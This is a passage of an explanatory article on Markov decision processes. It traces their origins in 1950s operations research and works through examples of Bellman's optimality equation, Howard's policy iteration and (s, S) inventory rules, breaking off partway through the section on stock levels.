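# Markov decision processes: from planning tool in operations research to model of an agent

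## What is a Markov decision process, and whom was it meant to help?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. Someone observes a situation, picks one of several actions, receives a reward or penalty, and then faces a new situation that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The model took shape in the 1950s, mostly in the United States, in work on military and industrial planning problems such as how many spare parts to hold, when to replace a machine, and how to divide scarce weapons among targets. It is named after Andrey Markov, the Russian mathematician who studied random sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Engineers, economists and ecologists use the model today, and its terms are the basic vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in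 which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards.

A decision brings in or costs money now and also affects what happens later, so the action with the largest immediate profit can be a poor choice. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* introduces the theory as a way of handling those two effects together.

### A machine that wears out

In a simple example, a workshop has one machine, which the foreman inspects every Monday. The machine can be in one of two *states*, in good order or worn. The foreman can take one of two *actions*, running the machine for the week or overhauling it. If he runs a machine in good order, it earns 100 that week and has a one in five chance of being worn by the next Monday. If he runs a worn machine, it earns only 60 because it spoils more of its output, and it stays worn. An overhaul stops production and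 requires paying for repairs, for a net loss of 20, but the machine is in good order by the next Monday.

The figures 100, 60 and −20 are the *rewards*, the numbers attached to each step. The one-in-five chance of wear and the certainty that an overhaul works are both *transition probabilities*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "always run" or "run if good, overhaul if worn".

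In the notation of Feinberg and Shwartz, r(x, a) is the reward for taking action a in state x, and p(y | x, a) is the probability that the next state is y. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened before. Feinberg and Shwartz allow policies much more elaborate than the workshop needs, in which the choice of action can depend on the system's entire history, the date or a coin toss. They call a policy stationary if the current state alone determines the action, in the same way every week.

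### The optimality equation

The foreman must decide whether to overhaul a worn machine. An overhaul leaves the workshop 80 worse off this week than running the machine would, because it loses 20 instead of earning 60. The later benefit depends on how long the workshop will keep using the machine, and the foreman can calculate it by starting with the last week and working backwards.

Write V(n, x) for the largest total reward that the workshop can expect from state x with n weeks left. With no weeks left the total is whatever the machine will then fetch, here zero. For every longer period the following equation gives the answer:

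V(n + 1, x) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + Σ p(y | x, a) · V(n, y) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states y. Each available action is scored by adding this week's reward to the best total obtainable afterwards, averaged over the states that may come next, and the action with the highest score is chosen. The calculation stays manageable because each step settles only one week's decision, with the best decisions for later weeks already worked out.

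The two right-hand columns give the workshop's total for each choice this week, assuming the best choices afterwards.

| Weeks left | Machine in good order | Worn: run it | Worn: overhaul it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | −20 |
| 2 | 192 | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 277.6 | 180 | 172 |
| 4 | 358.1 | 240 | 257.6 |
| 5 | 438.0 | 317.6 | 338.1 |

The foreman should overhaul a worn machine if four or more weeks remain, and otherwise leave it alone. Over a long period, the rule "run if good, overhaul if worn" earns an average of 80 a week, compared with 60 for a workshop that never overhauls.

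Many operations have no planned end, and a total over endless weeks may be infinite, so analysts often discount: they multiply each reward by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for every week of delay. The optimality equation then becomes

V(x) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + β Σ p(y | x, a) · V(y) ]

The equation no longer includes the number of weeks left, and the best rule is the same every week. For the workshop with β = 0.9, a worn machine is worth about 715 if the foreman overhauls it now and about 704 if the foreman runs it for another week first, so overhauling it now is better. With β = 0.7, which describes a very impatient owner, waiting is better. The unknown V is now on both sides of the equation, so nobody can solve it by starting at the last week and counting back. Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, is one way to solve it.

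Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied a more realistic version of this machine with several hidden sources of failure. The state records how many items have come out since each source was last inspected, and the decision is whether to carry on, inspect or replace. Bellman proved that, under suitable conditions, the best total over N stages grows in proportion to N in the long run, and the best decisions settle into one steady policy. He assumed that every state can follow every other under any decision, but added that weaker conditions would do. The workshop breaks the strict assumption, because a worn machine never recovers by itself, but it still shows the pattern, with each extra week adding about 80 to the best total.

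Bellman is not the only person credited with starting the field. Feinberg and Shwartz note that many experts give priority to Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games, since a stochastic game with one player is an MDP. They date the systematic study of MDPs from Howard's book.

### Manager, analyst and solver

In the formal definition, a "decision-maker" selects the action and collects the reward. The mathematics is the same whoever the decision-maker is. But in a firm or air force of the 1950s, several parties shared the work behind a decision, and it helps to distinguish them.

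The *manager* is the person or body that owns the objective and has the authority to act. The *analyst* turns the manager's problem into a model and reports the solution. The *solver* is the procedure that computes a good policy from the model. In the workshop, the owner is the manager. An analyst would have watched the machine for some months, estimated the chance of wear at one in five, and judged that two conditions, good and worn, were enough detail. The solver is the arithmetic in the table, which requires no contact with the machine and ends when the last column is complete.

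The division between manager and analyst was part of the doctrine of operations research, an applied science that grew out of the work of civilian scientists with the British and American forces in the Second World War. Its first textbook, *Methods of Operations Research*, was by Philip Morse, a physicist who had directed the US Navy's antisubmarine research group, and George Kimball, a chemist who had been his deputy. Morse and Kimball (1951) open by defining the field as "a scientific method of providing executive departments with a quantitative basis for decisions" about the operations those departments control. Gass and Assad (2011), in *History of Operations Research*, trace this definition back to the physicist Charles Kittel in 1947 and, with small changes, to the British scientist Charles Goodeve in 1948.

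Morse and Kimball write that operations research supplies only a "basis for decisions", because numbers seldom cover everything that matters and the executive must also weigh politics, morale and tradition. The operations research worker may point out such factors but "does not and should not make the decision", because having to decide makes it harder to look at the operation impersonally. In their experience, a trained analyst who moves into an executive post loses much of his usefulness as an analyst. They also say that analysis achieves nothing unless it reaches people with the authority to act on it. Their wartime study of convoy size mattered because the people who controlled the convoys had asked for it and could test its predictions.

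A committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, took the same position in 1951. Its report, *Operations Research*, says that analysis will sometimes solve a problem completely and counts the time this frees for the executive as a benefit, but it leaves responsibility for the decision with the administrator "in any case". This is weaker corroboration than it looks, because Morse, Kittel and Goodeve all sat on the committee. The report also adds a duty for analysts, who must make sure that executives know the limits of a solution and supply a new one when conditions change.

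Not everyone in the field believed that so much was left to the executive. *The Analysts' Bookshelf* (1953), the review column of the American operations research society's journal, ran a teasing review of the textbook by someone at the RAND Corporation, which did research mainly for the US Air Force. The reviewer said that a quantitative basis implied "just the opposite", that the analyst has arranged the problem so that the executive need only tell a larger number from a smaller one.

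The reviewer also criticised one of Morse and Kimball's favourite examples. Soldiers were queueing to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. An analyst noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing and proposed three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, and the queue vanished. In the review, an invented mess sergeant replies that the single rinsing tub let bacteria multiply and nearly a third of the unit fell ill. As soon as the analyst had gone, the sergeant switched to three rinsing tubs, which produced a long queue. The joke makes a fair point about the division of labour. The analyst had aimed to shorten the queue, but nobody with authority over the kitchen had said that its length was the only thing that mattered. A solver would not have caught the mistake, since it works only with the objective it is given.

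### Why the answer took the form of a rule

That disagreement matters more for an MDP, because its solution is a full set of instructions. While a study of convoy losses informs an admiral's thinking, a policy specifies an action for every state that the analyst has foreseen. The manager can then adopt the policy, amend it or put it aside.

Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, a history of Bellman's years at RAND, finds that the Air Force, RAND's customer, wanted rules its people could act on, and so favoured answers that specified what to do at each stage. Bellman's name for the method of working through a problem stage by stage, "dynamic programming", fits this setting because in military usage a program was a plan of action well before it was computer code. One of the first problems Bellman treated in this way concerned a gold-mining machine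 and two mines, with some chance that the machine would break down for good at each use. Klein explains that this was a version fit for publication, in which the machine stood for a bomber with an atomic weapon and the mines for its targets.

A policy suits such a client better than a fixed schedule because it covers whichever state comes about. Nobody can know in advance whether the bomber will survive the first raid, so a schedule of raids may be useless after a day. The US Navy had a similar interest. Klein describes research for its Office of Naval Research on stocks of spare parts. The military already used a rule for when to reorder and how far to restock, and the researchers looked for the best levels to use in it.

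Bellman himself gave more weight to the mathematics in his recollections. *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, by his RAND co-author Dreyfus, reprints passages from his autobiography. In them, Bellman recalls being intrigued that the solution to the gold-mining problem was easiest to state as an action rather than as a formula for the unknown function. He later came to think of a solution as "a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do". His account fits Klein's well enough, since Klein also reports that finding the best policy was often easier than finding the value function directly. The client wanted rules and the equations yielded them readily, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

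At first, the solver was often a group of people. Klein describes a 1947 Air Force planning project that relied on about ten human computers with desk calculators, and says its mathematicians could comfortably leave large problems to digital machines only from around 1955. By the later 1950s, the computer was often doing the optimising at RAND. It worked faster and could handle larger problems, but it had the same role as a clerk with a calculator. Both took in a model and gave back a policy, while somebody else set the objective, made the decisions and gave the orders.

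Reinforcement learning kept the states, actions, rewards, policies and optimality equation. But its researchers wrote about an *agent*, a system that chooses actions, collects rewards and usually learns as it goes, and an *environment* that responds to it. The agent now computed the policy itself, which had been the solver's job. Some of this is new technique, and some may only be new wording for the same calculation. What changed for the mathematics, and for the manager, when the solver came to be called the agent?

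## How did Howard's 1960 method find the best policy?

Ronald Howard invented policy iteration as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1950s. The method finds the best policy for a process that has no planned end. The solver starts with any policy, works out what it earns in the long run, uses the answer to look for a better action in each state, and repeats these two steps until no action changes. For a small problem the calculation takes only a few lines, so it is easy to see what the solver works out and what people had to supply beforehand.

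Howard, born in 1934, took degrees in electrical engineering and engineering economics at MIT in 1955 and stayed for a doctorate. Philip Morse was the official adviser for his thesis, *Studies in discrete dynamic programming* (1958), but Morse's co-author George Kimball advised Howard in practice, according to *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a memorial article from INFORMS, the American professional society for operations research. In it, colleagues of Howard recall him saying that Morse pursued mathematical elegance while Kimball wanted solutions to practical problems. Howard worked with Kimball on projects at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little and met Bellman while at MIT.

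The thesis grew into a 136-page book, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960). A year later, Bellman wrote that among methods of successive approximation "the most important one is due to R. Howard", a passage INFORMS quotes. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (2020), a survey of much later work, credits Howard with the first policy iteration algorithm for maximising average reward. Howard taught at MIT for seven years and became associate director of its Operations Research Center. By 1964 he was also teaching Markov decision processes to General Electric employees, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*. The biography calls him the father of decision analysis, the field he turned to next.

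Howard was especially interested in policies that are best over the long run, and businesses had problems of this kind. A mail-order firm, for example, must decide which customers to send its next catalogue. If it mails only to likely buyers, it does well on this catalogue but misses customers who would have ordered later because of it. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, 2006) cites Howard's recollections as evidence that people saw as early as 1960 that catalogue firms might gain by planning for long-run profit. It adds that firms were still mailing for immediate sales more than forty years later. A firm faces the same decision with every catalogue, and there is no last catalogue from which to work backward.

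### Counting back without a last week

Howard's book explains the method with a toymaker who sells one toy at a time. Each week the toy is either successful or a failure. If it is successful, the toymaker can pay for advertising to make the success more likely to last. If it is a failure, the toymaker can pay for research to make next week's toy more likely to succeed.

| Toy this week | Action | Chance of a successful toy next week | Expected reward this week |
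|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | No advertising | 0.5 | 6 |
| Successful | Advertising | 0.8 | 4 |
| Failed | No research | 0.4 | −3 |
| Failed | Research | 0.7 | −5 |

Both kinds of spending cost 2 now and raise the chance of success next week by 0.3. They pay for themselves if having a successful toy next week, rather than a failed one, is worth more than 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.7. But that value depends on what the toymaker does in all the following weeks.

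One way to find the best policy is to work backward from an imaginary last week, as the foreman did with the worn machine. This method is *value iteration*, which van der Wal (2010) also calls successive approximation in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*. The toymaker's best totals are as follows.

| Weeks left | Total from a successful toy | Total from a failed toy | Difference | Best actions this week |
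|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −3 | 9 | Neither advertise nor research |
| 2 | 8.2 | −1.7 | 9.9 | Advertise; research |
| 3 | 10.22 | 0.23 | 9.99 | Advertise; research |
| 4 | 12.222 | 2.223 | 9.999 | Advertise; research |

The totals are of little use to a toymaker who plans to stay in business, because they keep growing as long as the calculation continues. But the weekly increase is settling at 2, and the difference between the totals for the two kinds of toy is settling at 10. Value iteration only gradually approaches these two numbers, which describe the long run.

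It is also hard to know when to stop. The toymaker's best actions change after one week and then stay the same, but the actions alone don't prove that they will never change again. Suppose that in the earlier workshop example an overhaul loses 130 instead of 20. Counting back, the foreman would find that running a worn machine is best with one to fourteen weeks left, but that overhauling it becomes best with fifteen. An analyst who stopped after ten identical answers would have recommended the wrong rule for a workshop with no closing date, though the loss would be small, since the workshop would earn 60 a week instead of about 61.7.

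Analysts later found a remedy in the fact that the best long-run average always lies between the smallest and largest weekly increases across the states. For the toymaker, the last two rows of the table already give bounds of 1.993 and 2.002. Value iteration also takes little computation per week. Van der Wal counts about 100 million elementary steps for a problem with 1,000 states, 20 actions per state and 100 periods, which took a personal computer of 2010 a few seconds. Howard's method finds the two long-run numbers exactly by solving a set of equations in which they are unknowns.

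### Gain and relative values

Consider one fixed policy, and suppose that the toymaker follows it for n weeks. If n is large, the expected total is very nearly

n · g + v(x)

where x is the state at the start. The number g is the *gain*, the average reward per week in the long run, and it does not depend on the starting state. The number v(x) measures the head start that comes from beginning in state x. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, a paper that extends the method, calls these numbers *relative values*, since only the differences between them matter.

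The total for n weeks must also equal this week's reward plus the expected total for the remaining n − 1 weeks. Writing both totals in the form above and cancelling the terms in n leaves one equation for each state:

g + v(x) = r(x) + Σ p(y | x) · v(y)

Here r(x) and p(y | x) are the reward and the transition probabilities under the policy's action in state x. With N states, there are N equations but N + 1 unknowns (g and the N relative values v). The equations still hold if the same amount is added to every v, so the *evaluation* step sets one v to zero and solves for the others and g.

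In the *improvement* step, the solver goes through the states one at a time and scores every available action a by

r(x, a) + Σ p(y | x, a) · v(y)

using the relative values from the evaluation. It replaces the current action only if another has a strictly higher score. The score is this week's reward plus the head start that the action is likely to bring next week.

### The toymaker's two rounds

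Howard suggests starting with the policy that earns most in the current period, which for the toymaker means no advertising and no research. With v(failed) set to zero, the two evaluation equations are

g + v(successful) = 6 + 0.5 · v(successful)

g = −3 + 0.4 · v(successful)

The first equation rearranges to g = 6 − 0.5 · v(successful). Setting the two expressions for g equal gives 9 = 0.9 · v(successful), so v(successful) is 10 and the gain is 1. A toymaker who never spends on advertising or research therefore earns an average of 1 a week.

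The solver now scores all four actions with these relative values.

| Toy this week | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | No advertising | 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 |
| Successful | Advertising | 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 |
| Failed | No research | −3 + 0.4 × 10 = 1 |
| Failed | Research | −5 + 0.7 × 10 = 2 |

Advertising and research have the higher scores, so the new policy uses both. The second evaluation has the equations g = 4 − 0.2 · v(successful) and g = −5 + 0.7 · v(successful), which give a relative value of 10 again and a gain of 2. Because the relative values are unchanged, the scores are too, so no action changes and the solver stops. The gains of 1 for the first policy and 2 for the second match the book's results.

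The answer is easy to check here by evaluating all four policies. The gain is 1 with neither kind of spending, about 1.42 with research alone, about 1.67 with advertising alone and 2 with both. But a problem with 50 states and two actions in each has about a million billion policies, too many to evaluate one by one.

In the altered workshop, evaluating the policy "never overhaul" gives a gain of 60 and a relative value 200 higher for a machine in good order than for a worn one. Overhauling a worn machine then scores −130 + 200 = 70, against 60 for running it, so policy iteration switches to overhauling in its first round. Value iteration needed fifteen weeks of counting back to find the same switch. Policy iteration finds it sooner because the relative values already take account of the whole future.

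### Why a round cannot lower the gain

Howard gave a short proof that the changes to the policy work well together. This is not obvious, because the solver scores actions using the old policy's relative values and may change the actions in many states at once.

Call the old policy A and the new one B. For each state x, let d(x) be the score of B's action minus the score of A's action, both computed with A's relative values. The solver changes an action only for a higher score, so d(x) is never negative. Now subtract A's evaluation equation from B's. Writing Δg for the change in gain and Δv(x) for the change in relative value, the result is

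Δg + Δv(x) = d(x) + Σ p_B(y | x) · Δv(y)

where p_B stands for the transition probabilities under B. This has exactly the form of an evaluation equation, with d(x) in the place of the reward. It describes an imaginary business that moves between states as policy B dictates and earns d(x) a week. The gain of any such business is its average earnings, so

Δg = Σ π_B(x) · d(x)

where π_B(x) is the share of weeks that the process spends in state x under policy B. An average of numbers that are never negative cannot be negative, and the gain cannot fall. In the toymaker's case both scores rose by 1. Under the new policy the toy is successful in 7/9 of weeks and a failure in 2/9, so the gain should rise by 7/9 + 2/9 = 1, as it did.

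The same formula proves that the method cannot stop too early. Suppose it has stopped at policy A, but some policy B has a higher gain. Because it has stopped, no action in any state scores higher than A's, so d(x) is zero or negative everywhere. Then Δg cannot be positive, which contradicts B's higher gain. Checking each state separately is therefore enough to show that no combination of changes would raise the gain.

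The method eventually stops because the solver never returns to an earlier policy and there are finitely many policies to try. The gain rises whenever the solver changes the action in a state that the new policy keeps returning to. If the only changes are in states that the process eventually leaves for good, the gain stays the same but the relative values of some of those states rise. The solver changes an action only if the new one has a strictly higher score, since otherwise it could switch back and forth for ever between two equally good actions.

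Howard assumes that each policy has a single set of states that the process keeps revisiting. A firm with two product lines and no way of moving between them would break this assumption, and its average profit would then depend on which line it started with. Howard remarks that the extension to such cases is fairly easy.

If the manager discounts future money, the procedure is simpler still, because the discounted total is finite and the solver doesn't need to find the gain. The solver works out the present value of each state under the current policy, then picks the action in each state that maximises this week's reward plus β times the expected present value of next week's state. With β = 0.9, the toymaker's best policy is still to advertise and do research, and under that policy a successful toy is worth about 22.2 and a failed one about 12.3. Doing neither is better only when β is below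 about 0.69. Howard proves that each round leaves the present value of every state at least as high as before, so improving the prospects of a successful toy never harms those of a failed one.

### How many rounds it takes

A proof that the method stops doesn't rule out its visiting most of a million billion policies first. On ordinary problems a handful of rounds is usually enough, though each round takes a lot of computation. Solving the equations for 1,000 states by standard elimination takes about 300 million multiplications. Mathematicians have studied the worst case for decades and found that the method can need a very large number of rounds.

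Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, constructed problems in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Earlier examples relied on random transitions, but in these every action leads to a known next state, and no state has more than four actions. Zhong and Ye arranged the rewards so that successive policies count upwards in binary. Each step of the count takes at least one round, so every additional binary digit doubles the number of rounds.

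The trouble comes from changing all the actions at once. The solver picks the best action for each state as though the actions everywhere else will stay as they are, and then changes those as well. Dantzig's rule instead changes only the action with the largest improvement before evaluating the policy again. Although it changes fewer actions per round, Zhong and Ye prove that for average-reward problems without randomness, the number of rounds it needs grows only as a power of the problem's size. Ye and a co-author had already proved this for discounted problems. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference between the two methods to "algorithmic anarchy".

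A manager need not worry much about this. The discounted examples use a β that is below 1 by less than 1/4^N, where N is the number of states, so a payment in the distant future counts almost as much as one today. Ye had shown in 2011 that for any fixed β, such as 0.9, the work grows no faster than a power of the numbers of states and actions. The new result still settles a long-open theoretical question and explains why nobody managed to prove a good general bound.

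### The same problem as a linear programme

In 1960, the year of Howard's book, Alan Manne in the United States and F. d'Epenoux in France published another way to find the best policy, by turning the problem into a linear programme. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them. Manne worked with long-run averages and d'Epenoux with discounted totals. The approach was attractive in practice because firms with computers often already had programs for solving linear programmes.

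The trick is to ask how often the toymaker should take each action in each state. Let s₀ and s₁ be the shares of all weeks in which the toy is successful and the toymaker does not or does advertise. Let f₀ and f₁ be the shares in which the toy has failed and the toymaker does not or does pay for research. The average weekly profit to maximise is

6s₀ + 4s₁ − 3f₀ − 5f₁

The four shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They must also satisfy

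0.5s₀ + 0.2s₁ = 0.4f₀ + 0.7f₁

because in the long run the toy must go from success to failure as often as it goes from failure to success. The best solution has s₁ = 7/9, f₁ = 2/9 and the other two shares at zero. That is the policy of always advertising a success and always researching after a failure, and the profit is 2.

The two methods are closely related. The simplex method, the standard procedure for linear programmes, moves here from one policy to another by changing a single action. The dual variables it computes correspond to Howard's gain and relative values. Dantzig's rule for policies is the simplex method's original rule for choosing the next move.

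But the linear programme can handle additional constraints that policy iteration cannot, so van der Wal treats them under linear programming. Suppose that the toymaker's advertising agency is available for at most half of all weeks. This adds the constraint s₁ ≤ 1/2. The best profit drops to about 1.79, and the best policy no longer prescribes a fixed action for every state. When the toy is successful, the toymaker should advertise with probability 12/17, and when it is unsuccessful, the toymaker should still always do research. The limit applies to advertising across all weeks, so the solver cannot enforce it by scoring each state separately.

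### When decisions do not come once a week

Howard's original model moves in equal time steps. This suits the many business decisions that firms make weekly, monthly or annually, but not events that happen at irregular times, such as machine breakdowns. In the 1964 paper, Howard extends policy iteration to *semi-Markov* processes, in which the time spent in a state before the next move is random. De Cani, Jewell and Schweitzer independently found some of the same results.

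Howard opens the paper by writing that modern management problems are complex and call for "correspondingly sophisticated models". He lists maintenance, replacement, marketing, finance and inventory control as areas where his model can be used. He also says that the model reached its current form by "encountering practical situations that required successive generalizations". This is Howard's account of his own invention, but it fits what is known of his work with Kimball.

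The extension needs surprisingly little new data. An analyst might expect to need the full probability distribution of the time spent in each state. Howard shows that only the average time matters for the gain. If τ(x) is the average stay in state x, and q(x) is the average earnings per unit of time during that stay, including any lump sum at its end, the evaluation equation becomes

g · τ(x) + v(x) = q(x) · τ(x) + Σ p(y | x) · v(y)

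If every stay lasts one week, this equation reduces to the old one. There are as many equations to solve as before, and Howard points out that the greater generality requires no extra computation.

His example is a machine that is either running or broken. Management chooses between normal and expensive maintenance while it runs, and between an inside and an outside repair crew when it breaks.

| Machine | Action | Average stay in this state | Earnings per unit of time |
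|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Normal maintenance | 1/5 | 6 |
| Running | Expensive maintenance | 1/2 | 4 |
| Broken | Inside crew | 1/4 | −3 |
| Broken | Outside crew | 1/7 | −5 |

The earnings are the same as the toymaker's rewards. The four rates are 5, 2, 4 and 7 per unit of time, the first being the rate at which a running machine breaks down under normal maintenance. The toymaker's weekly chances of a change of state are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, so Howard had reused the toymaker's problem at ten times the speed. Policy iteration starts from normal maintenance and the inside crew, with a gain of 1, moves in one round to expensive maintenance and the outside crew, with a gain of 2, and stops. The solution differs from the toymaker's only in the relative value of the better state, which is 1 instead of 10 because a good or bad spell ends ten times as quickly.

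The same model also reproduces a formula that stock controllers had used for decades. Customers take items from a store one at a time, at an average rate λ. Each order for new stock costs A, whatever its size, each item in store costs h per unit of time, and new stock arrives at once. Howard takes the number of items in store as the state and finds that a firm ordering Q items at a time has an average cost of

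λA/Q + h(Q + 1)/2

per unit of time. The cheapest order size is close to √(2λA/h), the Wilson lot-size formula. Since only the average time between customers enters the calculation, the result holds equally for customers who arrive like clockwork and for those who arrive at random.

### What the toymaker has to supply

Policy iteration gives the toymaker both the best combination of actions and the advantage of a successful toy over a failed one, which is 10. If a rival offered the toymaker a proven toy to replace a failed one, any price below 10 would be worth paying. Howard similarly points out that, in the machine example, management can learn from the relative values how much more a running machine is worth than a broken one.

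Everything else comes from the toymaker, or from an analyst working for the toymaker. They had to decide that a toy is either a success or a failure and that the only possible responses are advertising and research, so the method cannot recommend cutting the price. They also had to estimate the probabilities, and the recommendation is fairly sensitive to them. If the chance that advertising keeps a toy successful were below about 0.72, instead of 0.8, the best policy would be to do research after a failure but never to advertise. To tell 0.8 from 0.72 with reasonable confidence, an analyst would need records of about a hundred weeks in which the toymaker advertised a successful toy. A bad estimate would not slow the solver down or invalidate the proof that its policy is the best one for the model it was given.

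The objective also comes from the toymaker. Maximising the long-run average makes sense for a firm that can survive a run of losses. A toymaker with a failed toy and only 4 in the bank may not survive a week of research that loses 5 on average, even though that research is part of the best policy. An analyst who knew the bank balance could add it to the state and attach a heavy penalty to running out of money. Policy iteration would work the same way on this larger model, and might well find a policy that delays research until the toymaker has the cash to pay for it.

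## How did analysts use the model to set stock levels?

A shop that orders too much pays to store goods it may never sell, and one that orders too little loses sales. Delivery charges and paperwork also make it cheaper to order rarely and in bulk. In a Markov decision process, the state is the number of items in stock, the action is the number to order, and customer demand is random. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, quotes a 1957 textbook which says that stock control had received more operations research than any other problem in business and industry. Some of that work is older than the name "Markov decision process".

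### Water and coal

The earliest case in Klein's account concerns a stock of water. Pierre Massé was an engineer at hydroelectric works in the Pyrenees when France went to war in September 1939. Coal was very scarce, and the electricity network could save it by running water through the turbines instead. But water released in one month could not be used in the next, so the network's managers had to decide how much to release each month to burn as little coal as possible over time.

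The hardest decision came at the end of summer. Autumn was wet in three years out of four, and water would then go to waste if the operator had kept the reservoir full, but drawing it down risked a shortage in a dry autumn. Suppose that water held back is useful only in a dry autumn, because in a wet one the reservoir overflows anyway. Holding back one more unit is then worthwhile only if it would save more than four times as much coal in a dry autumn as it would save today.

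Massé turned this comparison into a monthly rule. The operator should release more water as long as the next unit saves more coal now than it can be expected to save later. The immediate saving is easy to measure, but the later saving depends on rain, demand for electricity and all future releases. Massé therefore calculated the later saving backwards from a distant month, starting from an assumed value for any water left then. For months far enough before that one, the assumed value hardly affected the answer. To account for rain, Massé used the work of a colleague, Étienne Halphen, who had found that monthly inflows followed a simple Markov chain, with each month's inflow related to the previous month's.

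Massé presented the full method to the Statistical Society of Paris in 1944. Klein counts it among the earliest formal statements of what Bellman later called dynamic programming. Massé's solution, like Bellman's, was a rule that depended on the current state, which in Massé's problem was the level of the reservoir.

### Two numbers for the Navy

American researchers arrived at a similar method independently. In the summer of 1950, the Office of Naval Research brought two economists, Kenneth Arrow and Jacob Marschak, to RAND to study military stocks. They worked with the mathematician Theodore Harris. Arrow, Harris and Marschak regret in a footnote to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951) that they learned of Massé's work only after finishing their own. Klein cites a 1953 estimate that their client, the Navy, kept records on more than three million different items. Its aviation supply office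 alone had 250,000, about twice as many as General Motors.

Many businesses and some military units already used a *two-bin* system. The storekeeper takes items from the first bin until it is empty, then orders more and uses the second bin until the delivery comes. Klein sees the same arrangement in 1939, when General H. H. Arnold told aircraft manufacturers that he wanted 3,000 planes for operations and 2,000 in reserve, to last until the factories were in full production.

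Arrow and colleagues described the system with two numbers, a reorder point s and a maximum stock S. If the stock is at or below s, the storekeeper orders enough to bring it up to S, and otherwise orders nothing. This *(s, S) rule* is a threshold policy, which changes the action when the state passes a fixed level. Arrow and colleagues asked which s and S were best, but not whether a different kind of rule might be better.

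Their model has three costs. Placing an order costs K, whatever its size, holding a unit for one period costs h, and running out during a period costs a penalty P. (The letters h and P replace theirs.) If L(y) is the expected discounted cost of starting with stock y and following the rule for ever, then

L(y) = l(y) + β · E[L(y′)]

where l(y) is the expected cost in the current period, y′ is the stock at the start of the next one, E stands for the average over possible demands, and β is the discount factor. The equation doesn't choose between actions, because s and S already determine every order. It evaluates one fixed policy, as Howard's evaluation step did nine years later, and the analyst then searches for the pair with the lowest cost. Arrow and colleagues also let β approach 1, which gives the average cost per period, or Howard's gain with a minus sign.

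They worked out this average for a simple pattern of demand, the exponential distribution, in which small demands are common and large ones rare. If demand averages one unit per period, the average cost is

[ K + hS + P·e^(−s) + (h/2)(S² − s²) ] / (1 + S − s)

They found the best S for any given gap between S and s, and left the gap itself open. Minimising over the gap too takes only a little calculus and gives

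S − s = √(2K/h) and s = ln(P/h) − ln(1 + √(2K/h))

The gap between s and S is the Wilson lot size, which Howard later derived from his own model. The penalty doesn't affect this gap, so changing the penalty moves s and S by the same amount. With K = 8, h = 1 and P = 100, the storekeeper should reorder when stock falls to about three periods' average demand and restock to about seven. Doubling the penalty raises both numbers by only 0.7, so a rough estimate of the penalty is enough with this pattern of demand.

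*Economic theory and the world of practice*, an article celebrating the model, says it differed from existing models only in minor ways, by adding uncertainty and discounting. But storekeepers keep a reserve because demand is uncertain. If demand were perfectly steady, each order could arrive just as the last item left the shelf.

For more realistic demand, Arrow and colleagues expected analysts to find the two numbers by numerical methods, but did not describe those methods. Later, *Finding Optimal (s, S) Policies Is About as Simple as Evaluating a Single Policy* (Zheng and Federgruen, 1991) gave a method that needs only 2.4 times as much computation as working out the cost of one pair of numbers.

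### Three months in a small shop

With a small enough stock, an analyst can find the best policy by hand, without assuming a particular rule. For example, a shop might sell one product for three months and then close. Its shelf holds at most three items. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item and arrives immediately at the start of the month. The shop pays 1 for every item on the shelf after the delivery and sells each item for 8. In any month, customers ask for no items with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. Customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere, and anything left after the third month is worthless.

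The calculation starts with month three, the last month. One item on the shelf sells with probability 3/4, which brings in 6 on average, or 5 after the holding cost. Two items bring in an average of 6 after the holding cost, and three bring in 5, because demand never exceeds two. Ordering even one item costs 6, so any order that month loses money.

Suppose the shelf is empty in month two and the manager orders two items for 8. They earn 6 that month after the holding cost. The shop then enters month three with two items, one or none, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and that stock is worth 6/4 + 5/2 + 0 = 4 on average. The expected profit is 6 + 4 − 8 = 2. By the same method, ordering one item yields 0.25, ordering three yields 0.5 and ordering none yields 0, so two is the best order. Repeating the calculation for month one completes the table.

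| Items on the shelf | Month one | Month two | Month three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Order 3 (4.19) | Order 2 (2) | Order nothing (0) |
| 1 | Order nothing (8.06) | Order nothing (6.25) | Order nothing (5) |
| 2 | Order nothing (12.13) | Order nothing (10) | Order nothing (6) |
| 3 | Order nothing (14.19) | Order nothing (10.5) | Order nothing (5) |

The figures in brackets are the expected profits from that month to the end. A shop that starts with an empty shelf can expect a profit of 67/16, or about 4.19. A manager who looked only one month ahead would never order and so earn nothing, because no order earns back its cost within a month.

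A shop that starts empty and follows the table will never use the month-two instruction for an empty shop, because it orders three items and sells at most two in the first month. The instruction is for a shop that starts with one or two items and sells out, or one whose stock is stolen. Ordering two items in month one instead of three yields 4.125, only 1/16 less.

### When two numbers are enough

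The shop's best policy had the (s, S) form, with s = 0 and S = 3 in month one and s = 0 and S = 2 in month two, although the calculation did not require that form. We can see why the policy had this form by taking the value of having each number of items on the shelf after a delivery and subtracting the items' cost of 2 each.
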